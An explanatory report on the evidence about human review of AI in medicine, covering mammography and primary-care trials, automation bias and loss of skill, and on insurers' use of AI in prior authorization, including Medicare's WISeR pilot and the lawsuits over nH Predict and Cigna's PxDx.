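The trial also suggests that clinicians can be poor reviewers of AI advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, which, if they were right, means clinicians disregarded a lot of good advice.

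They may not have been right, because a clinician who has seen the patient can have reasons that aren't in the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this in two Nigerian clinics with 660 patients. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received an AI system's comments and revised the plan if they wanted to. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient. For 491 of the patients, the doctor later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

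The health workers liked the AI and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterward preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnoses or treatment. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. After the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more for urinary infections and anemia.

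AI is very good at making a medical note look thorough, and a reader who never met the patient may mistake that for better care. This is a problem for any study that relies on people reading notes, including both Kenyan studies.

In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, the AI made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. A fully trained doctor might choose better, but this is direct evidence that a person who makes the final decision doesn't automatically filter out an AI system's mistakes.

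### Why mammograms went better

The best result for people and AI working together comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

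The main measure was interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between screenings that were either missed or not yet visible at the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did so, since the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

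An earlier analysis also found that AI cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), and another found that it increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

The trial is good evidence for reducing human review, but not for eliminating it. Removing one of the two radiologists from mammograms that the AI considered low-risk did no measurable harm. A radiologist still read each one, and the trial had no AI-only group for comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether that remaining reading was necessary.

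Mammography suits this arrangement unusually well. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so neither depends on the other to ask the right questions. The AI also directs radiologists' attention to the women most likely to have cancer, while a doctor who must approve everything in order spends most of the day on cases with nothing wrong. Mistakes are easier to find too, because a missed cancer usually turns up within a few years, whereas a poor choice of antidepressant may never show up in statistics.

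### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should question it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI raised no alarm. A doctor reviewing AI prescriptions could make either mistake, by approving too high a dose or overlooking a drug interaction the AI didn't flag.

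Wrong suggestions from AI can make doctors much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

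Those radiologists were tested with an invented AI system that was wrong much more often than a good one would be, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to hospitals. Evidence from ordinary care is less alarming. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient got unnecessary drugs.

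The clinicians still caught about three-quarters of those errors. They could quickly check the computer's reading by looking at the same tracing. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify. If checking one refill means calling the patient, finding old lab results and reading a guideline, a doctor is likely to trust the AI instead.

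In the dermatology study, citations seem to have made physicians' decisions worse when the AI was wrong, even though citations make an answer easier to check. When physicians had started with the right answer and thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong one, they gave up their answer in only 2 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so perhaps the citations looked convincing in cases where they were already unsure. Still, a passage about the right disease can seem to prove an answer when it doesn't.

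Warning doctors may not be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed chatbot suggestions made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI.

A more promising remedy is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. In the dermatology study, where they did this, physicians who had the right answer kept it 65% of the time when the AI gave a wrong one. But a doctor who works out every case independently takes about as long as a doctor without AI, which eliminates most of the savings that made AI attractive. Deciding first also gives doctors an answer to defend, which may be why they so often rejected good advice.

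### Loss of skill

Automation bias can affect a doctor's judgment the first time they use a system. The loss of skill that the JAMA article predicts would take longer because it comes from lack of practice. As doctors lost skill, they would catch a smaller share of the AI's errors each year, even if the AI stayed the same.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In a 2025 study in Poland, which Agweyu and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI in some examinations, they detected growths less often in the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. It also can't show whether doctors would regain the skill with practice.

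The worry about doctors in training is that they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use chatbots to get answers may not learn to think of possible diagnoses themselves. This concern is reasonable, but much of the support for it comes from opinion articles and surveys, so the effect is not well established.

There is also some evidence that AI can teach clinicians. Korom and colleagues report that at Penda Health, among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's initial response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They take this as a sign that clinicians were improving, but the clinicians may instead have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

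Most trials are too short to show whether a doctor's review improves AI's medical decisions, since a hospital that introduces AI review today will depend on its doctors' judgment for decades. The physicians in the dermatology study spent about half an hour on the task, and the randomized trial in Nairobi enrolled patients for less than three months.

### Which tasks the evidence covers

Only the written questions allow a direct comparison between AI alone and AI with a doctor's review.

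| Task | Best evidence | Did it test AI alone? | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading screening mammograms | Randomized trial, 105,934 women | No | AI with at least one radiologist |
| Answering written dermatology questions | 46 physicians, 736 answers | Yes | AI alone |
| Treating patients in primary care | Randomized trial, 9,691 patients | No | Unclear; AI advice improved notes but not measured outcomes |
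| Refilling prescriptions | Doctors' agreement with the AI in Utah | No | Unclear |
| Diagnosing acne and starting treatment | No results yet from Utah's pilot | – | Unknown |

The result for written questions is evidence against assuming that a doctor's approval always makes an answer safer, but it shouldn't decide other cases. The Nigerian study shows that the same AI advice can look very different to someone who has examined the patient.

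Refills are where an answer would be most useful, and Utah's current rules won't provide a very precise one. If none of the 250 supervised refills required for each group of medicines caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

at the usual 95% level of confidence, or about one patient in 84. That would be unacceptable for a routine refill.

A better test would randomly assign patients to have their refills sent by AI alone or approved by a doctor first, and count the injuries and missed doses in each group. If serious harm affected one patient in 1,000 with a doctor's approval and two in 1,000 without it, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 47,000, is less than half the number enrolled in the Swedish mammogram trial.

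## AI in coverage decisions: how it is used and what each side says

Health insurers say they use AI mainly to approve care and that people make the decisions to deny it. Many doctors and patient advocates are not reassured, because insurers save money when they refuse to pay and software can influence a denial before a person signs it.

### One request, from submission to appeal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI of a patient's lower back. The doctor's office checks whether the patient's plan requires prior authorization. If it does, the office sends the insurer a request with billing codes for the scan and the diagnosis, along with notes explaining why the patient needs the scan. Some offices submit the request through an online portal, while others still fax it.

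The insurer's staff or software then compares the request with the plan's coverage rules. The rule for back scans might require six weeks of physical therapy first, unless the patient has signs of something urgent, such as cancer. If the notes clearly show the patient did the therapy, the insurer can approve the scan within seconds, without anyone reading the request.

Otherwise the request usually goes to a nurse, who can approve it or ask for missing records. If the nurse thinks the request doesn't meet the rule, a doctor working for the insurer decides. The patient's doctor can often discuss the case with the insurer's doctor by phone, which insurers call a peer-to-peer review. Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026) reports that only 16% of physicians in an AMA survey said the person on the other end of these calls was properly qualified.

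A denial letter gives a reason and explains how to appeal. The appeal goes back to the insurer, and if the insurer still refuses, the patient can usually ask an outside organization to review the case. Appeals take time, and a patient in pain may give up or pay for the denied care themselves.

The clinic submits the claim after the scan, and processing it is more mechanical. Software checks that the patient had coverage that day, that the codes fit together, and that the clinic hasn't billed twice, then looks up the price the insurer has agreed to pay. An insurer may refuse a claim over a mistyped code, so some claim denials involve no medical judgment.

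### What the software does

Much of the software in these steps applies fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "approve this scan if the diagnosis is on this list". This software isn't AI in the usual sense. The same request always gets the same result, and the insurer can look up which rule produced it.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, excluded fixed rules when it studied insurers' use of AI. Its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* counts only systems that learn patterns from data. Banning this kind of AI from claims wouldn't stop automatic denials, because a fixed rule can also deny a claim without anyone looking at it.

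An insurer might use a predictive model to estimate how long a patient will need nursing home care after a hip fracture, by comparing the patient with thousands of earlier patients of similar age, health and mobility. The estimate is useful for planning, but it doesn't show what this patient needs. If the model predicts the median stay, half of similar patients stayed longer, so an insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut off many people too early, even if the median were exactly right. Some of the earlier patients may also have gone home because their insurer stopped paying, in which case the model's estimates partly reflect insurers' past decisions.

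Language models can read doctors' notes and scanned records. For the back scan, a model could search eighty pages for evidence of physical therapy. One insurer told the NAIC that its tool pulls information from scanned documents so clinicians can review cases faster, and that clinicians must check and edit the output. Another insurer was exploring AI summaries of clinical notes.

In practice, a summary can determine whether a scan is approved. If the model misses the line about physical therapy and the insurer's doctor reads only the summary, the doctor will probably deny a scan that meets the rule. The insurer could still truthfully say that a doctor made the decision.

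### How many insurers use AI

Of the 93 insurers in the NAIC survey, 78 (84%) used AI somewhere in their business, which could mean marketing or fraud detection. The table covers the 76 that sell individual policies and shows how many used AI in coverage decisions. (Step therapy is a requirement to try a cheaper treatment first.)

| Use of AI | Using, planning or exploring | Already in use |
|---|---|---|
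| Reviewing prior authorization requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorization requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Deciding whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Other prior authorization work, such as reading records | 20 | 9 |
| Checking whether step therapy rules were followed | 16 | 9 |
| Determining eligibility for benefits | 20 | 10 |

38% of these insurers were already using AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 5% (four insurers) to review them for denial. The NAIC states in its summary that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", but that figure includes insurers that were only planning or exploring it. The four insurers already using AI for denials may not have let it deny requests alone, since a system that recommends denials to a doctor would also count.

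The survey in the regulators' memo gives a rough picture at best. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) reports that 62% of companies had AI in production for claims processing and 29% for prior authorization. Those percentages seem to leave out companies with no plans to use AI in the area, so the 29% is 18 out of 62 companies. That count is hard to reconcile with the 29 insurers that reported using AI for approvals in the individual market alone.

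The regulators' survey is also dated. Answers were due by January 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that current use is probably higher. The survey covered individual, employer and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. But the states promised not to use the answers to judge whether a company was obeying the law, which gave insurers less reason to hide anything.

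### The case for keeping AI out

The 46% of Pew's respondents who wanted AI to have no part in claims may share some of the objections of groups that represent doctors and patients.

One objection is that AI makes it cheaper for insurers to act on their financial motive to deny care. An insurer has little reason to question a $100 test if a nurse's review costs $30, but it can question every test it pays for if software can do the review for a few cents.

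The AMA fears that insurers' use of AI is already increasing denials. Its February 2025 news release, *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, reports that 61% of physicians shared this concern. The figure measures concern, not denials, and a doctor who receives a denial usually can't tell whether AI was involved.

Part of the complaint is that a patient may get a letter denying a scan as medically unnecessary without learning that the software missed a page of the record. According to Humphreys' memo, only 36% of insurers told consumers what data they collected for prior authorization and claims, and how they used it, beyond what federal credit reporting law requires. Only 44% let people correct such data for prior authorization. The insurer may not fully understand the system either, because most insurers using AI relied at least partly on components from other companies.

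Patients cannot see a human reviewer's reasoning either. Software could be easier to check if the insurer recorded what the system read and which rule it applied, and gave the patient that record. Hidden reasoning is therefore a good argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for keeping AI out of coverage decisions.

Critics also worry that a single fault could affect many patients, as they do with AI prescribing. At an insurer that handles 5 million requests a year, a fault affecting one request in 500 would affect 10,000 requests. Insurers can catch such faults by auditing their systems, but 25 of the 84 companies that answered the NAIC survey's question about audits said they didn't audit their AI models.

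A wrongful denial can cause serious harm. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state legislators, cited a KFF survey of patients whose claims had been denied. About a quarter couldn't get the recommended care, and about a quarter saw their health decline. The survey doesn't separate the effect of the denial from that of the illness, and some of the denials may have been correct under the patient's plan.

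Few of these critics call for excluding AI. In Insurance Business' *NAIC highlights AI challenges in health insurance sector*, Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, acknowledges that insurers often use AI effectively but says it is also causing harm. Rupe's *AI usage outpacing regulation, NAIC panel told* reports that Lauren Seno of the research organization NORC told regulators that AI in prior authorization lacks proper consumer safeguards. The AMA objected to "unregulated" AI. The 46% in Pew's survey took a harder line than Turner, Seno or the AMA.

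Much of doctors' anger is about prior authorization itself. In an AMA survey of 1,000 physicians in December 2025, 93% said it delays care at least some of the time, and 82% said it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (2026). Those problems would exist even if insurers didn't use AI, and insurers argue that technology can reduce them.

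### The insurers' case

In June 2025 the insurers' main trade association, AHIP, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced voluntary commitments. Insurers would require prior authorization for fewer services, answer more requests immediately, and have medical professionals review every request they refuse on clinical grounds.

They have since reported progress on the first of these. AHIP's president, Mike Tuffin, said insurers had cut prior authorizations by 11%, or about 6.5 million, according to SmartBrief's *AHIP26*. MedCity News (2026) reports a 15% reduction in Medicare Advantage. If 6.5 million is 11% of the total, insurers previously handled about 59 million requests and still handle more than 52 million. The commitment behind this reduction was to drop requirements, which insurers can do without AI.

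AI matters more for speed. BCBSA's *2026 will bring progress on simplifying prior authorization* describes a goal for 2027 of answering at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time. The patient who needs the back scan could then leave the doctor's office with an approved appointment. An insurer can't answer that quickly if a nurse has to read every request.

This goal is narrower than it sounds. It applies to approvals, so denials don't count, and only to electronic requests that arrive with all the necessary records. Suppose 60% of requests meet those conditions and insurers approve 90% of them. The share of all requests that would get an immediate approval is then

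0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 43%

That would still be a great improvement for those patients, but more than half of requests would take longer or end in a denial.

Many insurers may not be ready for even the technical part. A 2024 federal regulation requires them to have systems by 1 January 2027 that can exchange prior authorization requests and answers with doctors' software. Heath (2026) reports in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that only one in ten insurers and other payers was completely ready in a recent industry survey.

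Insurers also expect lower costs, since staff would spend less time typing in faxes and searching records. Tuffin said real-time answers would require insurers and doctors to "eliminate manual processes". Doctors' offices could save money too, and some of the savings might reach patients through lower premiums, though the commitments don't require this.

Another attraction of AI is consistency. Two nurses may read the same notes differently, so whether a patient gets a scan can depend on who reviews the request. One insurer told the NAIC that it used AI in handling new requests partly to make the process more consistent. Consistency helps patients if the system applies the rules correctly, but if it doesn't, they lose the chance that a different reviewer would have approved the request.

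Insurers respond to fears of AI denials by saying that clinicians make the denials. BCBSA describes medical review of clinical denials as "a standard already in place". But only 24% of physicians told the AMA that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials.

Both could be right. A retired eye surgeon is a medical professional, but a cardiologist might not consider that person qualified to refuse a heart procedure. Physicians also can't see how insurers review requests, so their answers partly reflect what they infer from denial letters and phone calls. The two sides disagree more about whether the reviewing clinician has the right expertise and enough time than about whether a clinician is involved.

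Critics doubt that the commitments will change much. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* argues that some of them restate existing legal requirements and that the rest have no outside enforcement. For example, insurers promised to cut prior authorization "as appropriate" for each local market, which lets each company set its own target. The AMA's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* points out that insurers also made prior authorization commitments in 2018. Only 33% of physicians in the AMA's latest survey expected the new ones to make a meaningful difference.

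Since the end of March, a federal rule has required insurers to publish how often they deny requests. This new data won't settle the matter because, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*, insurers don't have to report their reasons or break the figures down by type of service.

### Letting AI approve but not deny

Many people on both sides could accept a compromise in which AI may approve requests on its own but only a person may deny them. Some insurers already work this way. One told the NAIC that it designed its model to approve requests automatically or send them for normal human review, and "NOT to deny authorizations".

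The reasoning is that the two kinds of mistake harm different people. If AI wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money and can adjust the system. If it wrongly denies one, the loss falls on a patient who may be ill and unable to pay. An approval also gives patients what their own doctor recommended, so they have nothing to appeal. (A wrong approval isn't always harmless, since an unnecessary operation can injure someone.)

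This arrangement can reduce wrongful denials even if the human reviewers get no better. In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 850 of which meet its rules. If its reviewers handle them all and wrongly deny 10% of valid requests, they make 85 wrongful denials. If AI first approves 700 of the valid requests, only 150 valid requests reach the reviewers, who wrongly deny 15 at the same error rate.

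In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the 150 are probably the hard cases. If reviewers would have approved all of the easy 700 without the AI, all 85 wrongful denials would have been among the 150, and the AI would save time without preventing any of them.

It could even make things worse. Suppose the AI also approves 10 of the 150 requests that don't meet the rules. Reviewers would then see 290 requests, of which 140, or 48%, should be denied, compared with 15% before. Reviewers who get used to denying about half the requests they see, and who know the AI did not approve any of them, may stop looking for reasons to approve.

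An approve-only rule also doesn't require the AI to approve anything. An insurer could set the AI to approve only the most obvious cases and leave the rest for an overworked doctor to review. The AI would never deny a request, but those patients would go without care while they waited.

Pew's survey can't show how many Americans would accept this compromise, because it wasn't one of the three options. Its approvals would fall under the option for AI alone, and its denials under the option for human review. Nobody has asked the 46% who wanted no AI about this arrangement, but some of them might not object to faster approvals if they knew a person would handle every denial.

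### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government is trying a version of this compromise in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue it through 2031.

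WISeR covers more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some participating states, skin substitutes for wounds. WISeR excludes emergency and inpatient-only care. Private technology companies review the requests under Medicare's existing coverage rules and may use AI to do so.

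CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the process. A doctor can send a request to the company for that state, which should answer within three days, or two if a delay would endanger the patient. The aim is automatic approval "wherever possible", and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit any number of times and ask to speak with a clinician at the company. CMS also planned to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet the rules.

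Doctors can provide the treatment without asking in advance, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor risks not being paid.

The government argues that some of this care is useless or harmful. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) explains that doctors in traditional Medicare earn a fee for each service, which can encourage unnecessary ones. CMS points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Doctors who ask first also learn, before treating a patient, whether Medicare will pay. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that early figures suggest WISeR is reducing use of the targeted services, but adds that some patients might have benefited from them.

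AcademyHealth and Yaver argue that WISeR creates administrative barriers and delays critical care. They find it ironic that CMS announced the model within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization. CMS replies that the two policies are compatible because WISeR targets services prone to abuse, while the pledge removes reviews that serve no purpose. Before the launch, the American College of Physicians warned of unintended consequences in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

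### How WISeR pays its reviewers

The most serious objection is that CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that this pay depends on requests that didn't lead to a paid claim (cited in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). By contrast, Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

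CMS has tried to offset the companies' incentive to refuse coverage. It audits their decisions, cuts the pay of companies that make too many mistakes, and can remove them from the program. A company also loses its payment for a refusal if someone later wins an appeal against it.

A refusal in advance can't be appealed. The doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim and appeal if Medicare denies it. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no denied claim to appeal, and the company appears to keep its share of the savings.

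Audits therefore have to do most of the work, and a made-up example shows how much. Suppose a company earns 10% of the savings on a $1,000 injection, or $100, and that appeals reverse one in ten of its wrongful refusals. On average, it keeps $90 from each wrongful refusal. If CMS audits one decision in 20, it would have to charge this much for every wrongful refusal it finds to cancel the gain:

$100 × (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = $1,800

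The threat of losing the contract might deter a company more than any fine. But paying for each review, as Medicare does with its other contractors, would remove the incentive rather than offset it.

### WISeR's first year

Between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six companies over problems with the launch, according to letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained after suing for records of the program. Hanson reports that New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Arizona's had sent no decision letters. Ohio's missed two deadlines for opening its online portal, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials in Washington.

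New Jersey's contractor took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Arizona's contractor blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Late letters and a broken portal are administrative failures that reveal little about how well the AI evaluates requests. But they still matter to patients, because treatment can't go ahead until the contractor sends the approval.

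EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) made similar complaints. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. The hospitals lose income when WISeR delays a procedure, and the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. Still, even a four-week wait is much longer than the three days CMS promised.

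Congress has come close to stopping the program. In June a House committee voted to block its funding (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but the spending bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

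WISeR was still running in early December 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Opponents could try again to defund it in the next spending bill, and Democrats, who backed the repeal, take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services.

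## Does human review prevent wrongful denials?

Human review doesn't reliably prevent wrongful denials, meaning refusals to pay for care that the patient's plan covers. A doctor who signs a decision takes responsibility for it, but may not have read the patient's records or felt free to disagree with the software.

Three lawsuits against large insurers are largely about that gap. None has gone to trial or produced a ruling on whether software caused wrongful denials. Better evidence comes from federal inspectors, who checked a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that about one in eight should have been approvals. Federal rules already required a qualified professional to review denials on medical grounds.

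### UnitedHealth, Humana and nH Predict

The best-known case began in November 2023, when patients and families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of nursing home care someone will need after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth owns the tool's developer, naviHealth. The tool compares each patient with about six million earlier ones, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry.

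The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. They allege that the nH Predict tool ended the coverage. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

People clearly took part in these decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) notes that UnitedHealth has named the doctors who reviewed the lead patients' cases. The company says thousands of doctors and care coordinators were involved in ending coverage for all the patients the suit might cover. The two sides dispute whether these people made the decisions themselves or passed on the tool's.

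The news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. Potter adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to the average stay, a reviewer could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. A reviewer with such a goal has a strong reason to follow the prediction, however the patient is recovering. The court hasn't ruled on whether the goal affected anyone's coverage.

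In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The patients' case against UnitedHealth is narrower than most headlines about it suggest. The patients could win by proving that software made the decisions, or lose if UnitedHealth proves that doctors did, regardless of whether the decisions were medically right.

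The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, and how much the company expected to save on care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended ending coverage. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions at all.

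*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The patients also want back part of the premiums they paid. In *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they object that UnitedHealth waited too long to raise a defense based on regulators' approval of insurance prices.

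Humana also used nH Predict, and members of its Medicare Advantage plans filed a similar suit in 2023. They allege that Humana disciplined or fired employees who departed from the tool's predictions, and that it agreed to pay whenever a patient's appeal reached a judge, so that no one at a higher level of appeal examined the tool. In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky assumed these allegations were true, as courts do at that stage of a case, but did not rule on whether they are.

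The Kentucky court let the contract claims continue for much the same reason as the Minnesota court did. Humana's members say they paid for an individual assessment and got a prediction instead. They are suing on behalf of everyone who bought the plan, including people who never needed care. Humana argues in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that federal law blocks the remaining claims and that members' situations differ too much for a class action.

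### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The suit against Cigna concerns PxDx, a system that checks whether the treatment on a claim matches preset criteria. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). In total, the doctors' reviews would have taken

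300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 75 full-time doctors.

A fast denial can still be correct. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, the doctor may have little else to read. But a doctor who spends a second on the claim adds nothing to the software's check, and can't notice that the clinic mistyped the diagnosis or that the patient's records contain a good reason for the test.

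Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. If, as the patients say, PxDx applies fixed criteria, keeping AI out of claims decisions might not end its use.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on claims that six patients had brought against Cigna. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that all six had failed to show that Cigna owed them benefits, though Drozd allowed them to amend those claims. He let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had failed in its duty to act in members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care is needed.

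Three of the six patients who sued over PxDx turned out not to have had claims denied through it. Cigna said that PxDx denials come with a separate letter and that these patients had received none, and they had no evidence to the contrary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). So even people who sued over the software couldn't tell whether it had handled their claims. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, did get a letter that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned how Cigna used it from ProPublica's article.

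By August 2026, only Rentsch and one other named patient remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and proposed that the patients apply for class status by 29 October. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

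### Why reversal rates mislead

Many posts and articles say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the UnitedHealth complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Those numbers reveal almost nothing about how often the denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 20 of them, and 18 of those appeals succeed, which is a 90% reversal rate. If the appeals were all decided correctly, 18 denials were wrong and two were right. The other 9,980 could be all right or all wrong, so the true share of wrong denials is somewhere between

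18 / 10,000 = 0.18%

and

(18 + 9,980) / 10,000 = 99.98%

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for all denials. But whether a patient appeals also depends on their health and their doctor's willingness to do the paperwork, and the sickest patients may have good cases but no energy to pursue them.

The national figures have a milder version of the same problem. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, at least in part. The share of wrong denials could be as low as about 10% (0.12 × 0.80) if every unappealed denial was right, or as high as 98% if every one was wrong. KFF's figures for 2024 are similar. Insurers denied about 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, and roughly 81% of appeals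 succeeded.

Some insurers also have reversal rates nearly twice as high as others, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. A high rate could mean that an insurer makes more mistakes, or that it gives in more easily when someone complains.

Appeals are even rarer outside Medicare. KFF found that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers reversed 44% of those appealed. Many of these denials were over paperwork or services the plan excluded, so a medical reviewer might have had little to decide.

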